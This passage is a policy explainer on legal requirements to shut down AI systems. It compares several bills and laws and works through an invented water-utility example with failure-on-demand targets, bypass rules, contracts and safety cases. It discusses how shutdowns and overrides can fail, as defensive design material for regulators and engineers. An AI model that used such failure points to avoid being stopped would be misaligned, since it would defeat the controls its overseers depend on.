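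One proposed UK amendment covers data centre shutdowns and exercises to rehearse them. A data centre could stop a model without its developer's help by cutting the power, but this would also stop everything else in the building, possibly including the tool that cancels an agent's payments. Exercises would help reveal such problems in advance. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls a legal kill switch without the technical means behind it "a declaration rather than a control".

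Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act mainly restricts the state's own power to limit people's use of computers. It also requires a company that lets an AI system control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. This is milder than the bill's short title, which mentioned requiring shutdowns of AI-controlled critical infrastructure. The Act does at least put the duty on the deployer. A good policy would cover how to return to human control, but the Act sets no deadline for doing so and requires no test.

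### The texts side by side

Neither SB 53 nor Montana's Act requires a shutdown capability, so the table leaves them out.

| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's 2026 proposals | EU AI Act: high-risk systems | EU AI Act: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In a House committee | Recommendations | Law, with many duties postponed | Law, enforceable since August 2026 |
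| What must stop | Training, the model and its derivatives | Inference, user access, chosen accounts or the whole system | The model | The system | The model's availability or use, if the Commission requests it |
| Safe state | None | None; the agency must consider backups | None announced | Required but not defined | None |
| Time limit | "Promptly" | "As soon as practicable" to confirm the stop | "Immediate" | None for the button; at most 15 working days for corrections that a regulator orders | None fixed in advance |
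| Other companies' machines | Excluded, but large computing clusters had their own duty | Unclear; large hosts and deployers may have their own duty | Not settled | Sellers and users each have duties | Recall, with no method |
| Separation | Outside auditors | Government check after an order | Independent verifiers | A person at the company using the system | The Commission can evaluate the model |
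| Tests of the shutdown | None | None | A demonstration; the order also raised ongoing checks | General testing before sale, with no interval for the button | None |
| Acceptable failure rate | None | None | None announced | None | None |

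## What would a testable shutdown requirement say?

A testable requirement specifies one system and one harm, with enough numbers for an outsider to check whether the system complies. No law or bill does this yet, so the following example is invented. A developer's model runs on a cloud company's machines. A vendor has built the model into an agent that 400 water utilities use to schedule maintenance. The agent decides which equipment to take out of service and sends work orders to repair crews' tablets.

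Each treatment works has two pumps that add chlorine, and one is enough. If the agent sends crews to both on the same morning, undisinfected water could reach people's homes. The requirement for one utility might read:

> If an order would leave a treatment works without a working chlorine pump, the utility must reach the safe state within 30 minutes, without help from the vendor, the cloud company or the developer. It may fail to do so at most once in 50 demands.

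The table gives the details, and all its numbers are illustrative. In the isolated version, the utility runs the model on its own disconnected server. In the open-weights version, the vendor has downloaded a public model and runs it on rented machines.

| | Cloud-hosted model | Isolated network | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Crews follow the agent's orders and switch off the last chlorine pump | Same | Same |
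| Trigger | A program finds such an order, the operator on duty presses stop, or another company warns that the model is unsafe | Same, but warnings come by phone | Same, but the model's developer may never send a warning |
| Safe state | The agent can send no orders, crews have confirmed that unsafe orders are cancelled, a chlorine pump is running, and people do the scheduling | Same | Same |
| Time limit | 30 minutes at the utility; 60 minutes for all the vendor's customers after a warning | 30 minutes at the utility; 4 hours after a warning | As for the cloud, but no limit for other people's copies |
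| Target PFD | 0.02 | 0.02 for the automatic stop; 0.1 for one that starts with a phone call | 0.02 at the utility; none for the model as a whole |
| Stopped share | 98% of the vendor's customers, with a list of the rest | Every copy at the site, as reported by the utility | 98% of the vendor's customers; **cannot be met** for other copies |
| Second path | The operator disables the agent's account and radios the crews | Same, or switch off the server | Same as for the cloud |
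| Test interval | Monthly and after every change; a night exercise once a year | Same, run by the utility's staff | Same as for the cloud |
| Evidence | The utility's own logs, an assessor's report and a safety case | Same, but the assessor has to visit | Same, plus the developer's case, before release, for publishing a model it can't recall |
| Responsible party | Utility for the safe state; vendor for the shutdown software; cloud company and developer for stopping the model and giving warnings | Utility for everything except warnings | Utility and vendor; cloud company for its machines; developer before release only |

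### Choosing the entries

The requirement deliberately defines the hazard narrowly. A utility would need a separate requirement for, say, an agent that takes a sewage pump out of service before a storm, because the safe state and the time available would differ.

Two people would apply the trigger the same way, since it only involves counting the pumps that would still be running. An ordinary program can do the counting, but it should read each pump's status from the plant's sensors, not from the equipment list the agent uses. Otherwise, if the list wrongly showed a broken pump as working, the program would make the same mistake as the agent.

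The operator can also press stop, but the utility shouldn't count on it. People sometimes fail to press a stop button even for a trapped man, and a bad maintenance schedule is much harder to recognise. *The Law of Stop* describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

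Suppose a crew needs at least an hour to reach a pump and switch it off, and the tanks after it hold two hours' supply. Undisinfected water would then reach the first homes three hours after a bad order at the earliest. A 30-minute limit leaves another half hour to try the second path before any crew can touch the pump. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives the general rule that people or safeguards must be able to detect and intervene faster than the AI system acts. If the agent could switch off pumps itself, the program would have to check each command first, as with instant payments.

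The safe state has to include orders already on the crews' tablets, as it does the queued payments. If a crew has taken one pump apart, that pump has to stay off until the crew is clear, and the other has to run.

The target PFD is based on the agent sending such an order once every two years and the utility tolerating the harm once in 100 years. Dividing the tolerable rate by the expected rate, as for the fuel tank, gives 0.02. An ordinary alarm, with a PFD of 0.1 at best, isn't good enough. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, a guide for offshore inspectors, includes industry guidance on claiming a PFD between 0.1 and 0.01. The alarm must be separate from the normal controls and stay on view while it is active. The operator must have training for that particular failure, and someone must audit how well operators respond. The table therefore specifies an automatic stop, with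 the operator as a backup.

At one failure per utility every 100 years, 400 utilities would have four incidents a year, and a national regulator would probably object. A chlorine sensor that automatically closes the works' outlet would be a better answer than lowering the PFD to 0.002, which isn't realistic while the shutdown still relies on crews to respond. If the sensor failed one time in ten, incidents would fall from four a year to one every two and a half years. The sensor would also catch mistakes that have nothing to do with AI.

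The percentage of customers that have stopped running the model matters when the developer warns that the model itself is faulty. If each customer's stop fails one time in 100, independently of the others, the vendor will miss the 98% target about one time in 50. The list of customers still running the model is as important as the percentage, because somebody has to phone them.

For the second path, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* suggests shutting down the infrastructure, isolating the network or revoking credentials. The utility's operator can revoke credentials from its own maintenance system, with a login that doesn't depend on the vendor. Radio is better than the tablets for reaching crews, because the tablets may be showing the wrong orders.

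Monthly tests would give a PFD of about 0.01 at the fault rate assumed earlier for a shutdown script. That leaves the other 0.01 for faults the tests miss.

The isolated utility can meet most of these entries without outside help. Its weak point is receiving a warning from the developer, which requires someone to answer the phone. The local entries still apply to a model with open weights, because the hazard comes from the vendor's product. Nobody can meet the stopped share for copies elsewhere, which hardly matters for chlorine pumps but would matter a lot for a model that helps people write malware. In that case, the duty has to fall on the developer before release, and afterwards on the cloud companies that rent out machines large enough to run the model.

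### Passing the duties down the chain

The utility normally has a contract only with the vendor, so the vendor has to get promises from the cloud company and the developer and pass them on to the utility. Process companies face a similar problem when one contractor designs and builds a whole plant, and The 61508 Association (2023) has a guide to dividing the safety roles in such contracts.

Standard AI contracts are a poor starting point. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which compares six model providers, found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or required the provider to announce changes. Anthropic says it gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but this is in its documentation, which it can change at any time, and not in its commercial terms.

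Some buyers already ask for stop clauses. But Monique Bhargava, the lawyer TechTarget interviewed, thinks some US states won't accept a company's defence that it only developed or only deployed the model. So although a contract can divide the costs of a failure, it may not protect any of the companies from a claim.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual kill switch, which revokes an agent's authority and every credential derived from it, including sub-agents' credentials. The parties agree beforehand on notice periods and on milder restrictions for when a full stop would be too disruptive. The revocation also settles the legal status of what the agent has already done, which would help if a job were cancelled while a crew was halfway through it. But the clause works only if the maintenance system checks whether a credential is still valid.

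Terms.Law, a legal website, describes substitution clauses as the most valuable contract language of June 2026, because companies that could switch models without renegotiating kept operating. It recommends that the clause set a minimum quality for the substitute. The utility's clause should also require the agent to stay off until someone has tested the substitute against the chlorine-pump rule.

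The vendor also needs a **register of deployments**. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises buyers to find out which models each of their tools contains and whether the vendors have tested fallbacks. HSE requires something similar of major-hazard sites, whose safety reports must give each safety function a unique identifier. For each utility, the register could record:

- an identifier, the model version and the cloud region it runs in
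- who can stop the agent, and by which two paths
- two phone numbers that people answer at night
- the date and result of the last test

It is easy to promise night-time contacts and still set them up badly. Suppose the developer phones the cloud company, which phones the vendor, which phones the utility, and each call has a 90% chance of being answered. The warning reaches the utility only 73% of the time. If the developer's alert instead starts an automatic system at the vendor that calls every utility directly, only the utility has to answer. Adding a second number at the utility raises the chance of an answer from 90% to 99%, provided that the two phones are not on the same desk.

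The register can become useless if the vendor lets a consultancy sell the agent under another name, because the consultancy's customers may not appear in it. The contract should therefore ban resale unless the reseller accepts the same duties and registers its customers. Cloud companies can't easily enforce these terms alone, since they may see only the vendor's account. *Beyond Training* points out that checks on cloud customers suit large, identifiable companies that book long training runs, whereas use of a finished model consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by programs.

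### Bypassing the shutdown for an afternoon

Sooner or later, somebody will need to disable the shutdown temporarily, which engineers call a bypass or an override. For example, the program might keep stopping the agent while the utility replaces its pump sensors, because it can't read them.

HSE expects offshore operators to have written rules for who may approve an override, how long it may last and what risk assessment it needs. Overrides of safety-critical equipment need approval from someone more senior, and longer overrides need further approval. Staff must mention active overrides at each shift handover, and the company must audit them. Inspectors look for emergency-shutdown overrides that have lasted more than one shift, and overrides that someone applied at a remote panel without telling the control room.

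The effect of an override also depends on which part staff disable. Ignoring one faulty sensor leaves the others working, but blocking the final action disables every trigger that relies on it. Several small overrides can together do the same damage, so whoever approves a new one has to check those already active.

Even short bypasses can make the utility miss its PFD target of 0.02. One eight-hour bypass a month comes to 96 hours a year, which adds 0.011 to the 0.01 already coming from faults between monthly tests. The simplest solution is to turn off the agent during the bypass and let people schedule the work. If the agent has to stay on, a person should approve every order, and the bypass should end automatically after the shift.

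The Energy Institute, a professional body, has performance measures for the number of bypassed safety devices and the number overdue for return to service. A regulator could ask the vendor for both figures across its 400 customers. The vendor could provide them without revealing anything about a utility's water system, and if the number overdue rose, the regulator would have warning before an accident.

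### When the model changes underneath

HSE's guide requires someone to authorise every change to a safety function's software and settings. That is harder when another company can change the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* found that four of the six providers use aliases, general model names that they redirect to newer versions over time. An agent that calls an alias could get a different model overnight, so the vendor should use a fixed version, which four of the providers also offer.

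Even when a model version is fixed, the system around it can change. Anthropic makes the firmest promise of stability, but that promise excludes safety filters, default settings and infrastructure. Claude Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new filter and unchanged weights, so checking only the weights would have missed the change.

In this example, a new model is unlikely to break the shutdown, because the program that counts pumps is separate from the model. But the new model could send dangerous orders more often. If it sent one every year instead of every two, the same shutdown would allow the harm once in 50 years instead of once in 100. After each change, the vendor should repeat the shutdown test and compare how often the program catches a bad order with how often it did before.

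### What an assessor checks before start-up

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) describes how assessors judge whether a safety system will reduce the risk as much as it should. The association recommends assessments after specification, after design and after installation, all before start-up. Many companies wait for the last of these, when mistakes are expensive to correct. Further assessments follow once the system has been in use and whenever someone modifies it.

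An assessor at the water utility would check that:

- the hazard study covers every way of losing both pumps, including one that is already broken
- the installed system matches the specification, and someone has dealt with earlier findings
- staff have written procedures for operation, maintenance and emergencies, and training in them
- tests have shown that the installed system meets each requirement, including the 30-minute limit

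The association distinguishes making a system work from showing that it does what the specification requires. Project teams often miss this distinction at the last check and assume that a system that runs has passed. Test records must also identify exactly which items the testers used. For the agent, they must give the versions of the model, the vendor's software and the pump-counting program.

Assessors often find that a specification omits the real demand rate, the required speed or the criteria for success. The AI Kill Switch Act omits all three. According to the association, almost half of past serious incidents came from errors in the specification, so a regulator that only watched a shutdown test would miss many of the likely causes of failure.

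The assessor can accept the system, accept it with conditions or reject it. For a SIL 1 function, an independent person within the company is often considered enough. An outsider would be better here, because the shutdown involves several companies and an employee of one can't easily inspect the others.

### A safety case for one hazard

The utility still has to show how all this evidence fits together. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It has four parts, which for the utility could be:

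- **Scope:** this version of the agent, at these treatment works, where no crew can switch off a pump within an hour of an order.
- **Objective:** the agent causes undisinfected water to reach homes at most once in 100 years.
- **Argument:** it sends a dangerous order at most once every two years, and the shutdown fails at most once in 50 demands.
- **Evidence:** records of dangerous orders, monthly tests, the night exercise and the assessor's report.

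The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the company proves otherwise. Writing down the scope also shows when the company's argument no longer holds. If the utility starts letting the agent control pumps directly, the one-hour assumption is false and the argument fails, even if the system still passes every test.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners consider them effective. A company writing its own case also has a reason to choose favourable evidence.

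They are more convincing for the utility than for a general-purpose model, because the utility can count bad orders and failed stops. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that the yearly chance of its AI system killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million. No practical number of tests could show that, so the case would depend on whether the reviewer believed the argument.

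### Are the numbers too precise?

A critic could fairly say that a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.02 looks scientific but is based on two guesses. Nobody knows how often the agent will send a dangerous order, and engineers can't calculate the probability of most software faults from failure records.

A probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.02 is a guess, but a law that requires shutdown "promptly" also relies on a guess, and a regulator can't check that one against anything. With a PFD of 0.02, the utility can record the first year's dangerous orders and find out if the guess was wrong. The utility should publish a range and treat 0.02 and 0.03 as practically the same. The critic is right about deliberate attacks, for which a time limit and a test against a real opponent are more useful than a PFD.

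### Can a small utility afford it?

Bhargava expects opposition to the AI Kill Switch Act because building shutdowns into systems is costly. A town with two maintenance schedulers couldn't design its own shutdown.

The vendor can do most of the work once. If the software, tests and assessor cost it $1 million a year, that is $2,500 for each of its 400 customers. The utilities can also share test results. Showing a PFD below 0.02 takes about 150 tests without a failure. At one test a month each, one utility would need more than 12 years to complete them, but all 400 together would need less than two weeks. Those tests would cover the shared software, and each utility would still have to check its own passwords, radios and night staff.

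A utility that can't manage even that can instead have the agent draft the schedule and a person approve each order before the crews see it. This is less convenient, but the utility no longer needs a fast shutdown for orders that nobody has read. A tired scheduler may still approve a bad order, so the utility should keep the pump-counting program.

### Who gets to see inside the utility?

*Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual requests to a model intrudes on users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run. A utility's requests could also reveal which pumps are broken.

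The developer needs to know only how many deployments have stopped and when, and the regulator needs to be able to check a sample. The register is more sensitive than this information, because a list of water companies, their AI systems and the people who can switch them off would be useful to an attacker. The vendor should keep the names and give the developer only identifiers. The developer then has to trust the vendor's count, so an assessor should check some entries on site. Isolated utilities would keep their own logs and show them only to the assessor.

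### Does it discourage open models?

*The Model You Depend on Can Be Switched Off*, an article on the technology company C5i's blog, recommends that companies include open models among their options because nobody can switch them off by directive. A law requiring every developer to stop 98% of all copies would remove that protection by making it illegal, in practice, to publish weights.

The worked requirement avoids this by making whoever runs a copy responsible for stopping it. An agent built on an open model can meet every local entry in the table, and the utility can restart it without a developer's permission. The AI Kill Switch Act also exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, which would protect many researchers.

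The duty before release is a burden on open developers, so it should apply only to models with a high marginal risk. It wouldn't be entirely new, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve companies' policies included conditions for halting plans to deploy a model. A developer that publishes weights would need stricter conditions than one that runs the model itself, because it can't undo the release. This would delay some useful models and might prevent the release of a few.
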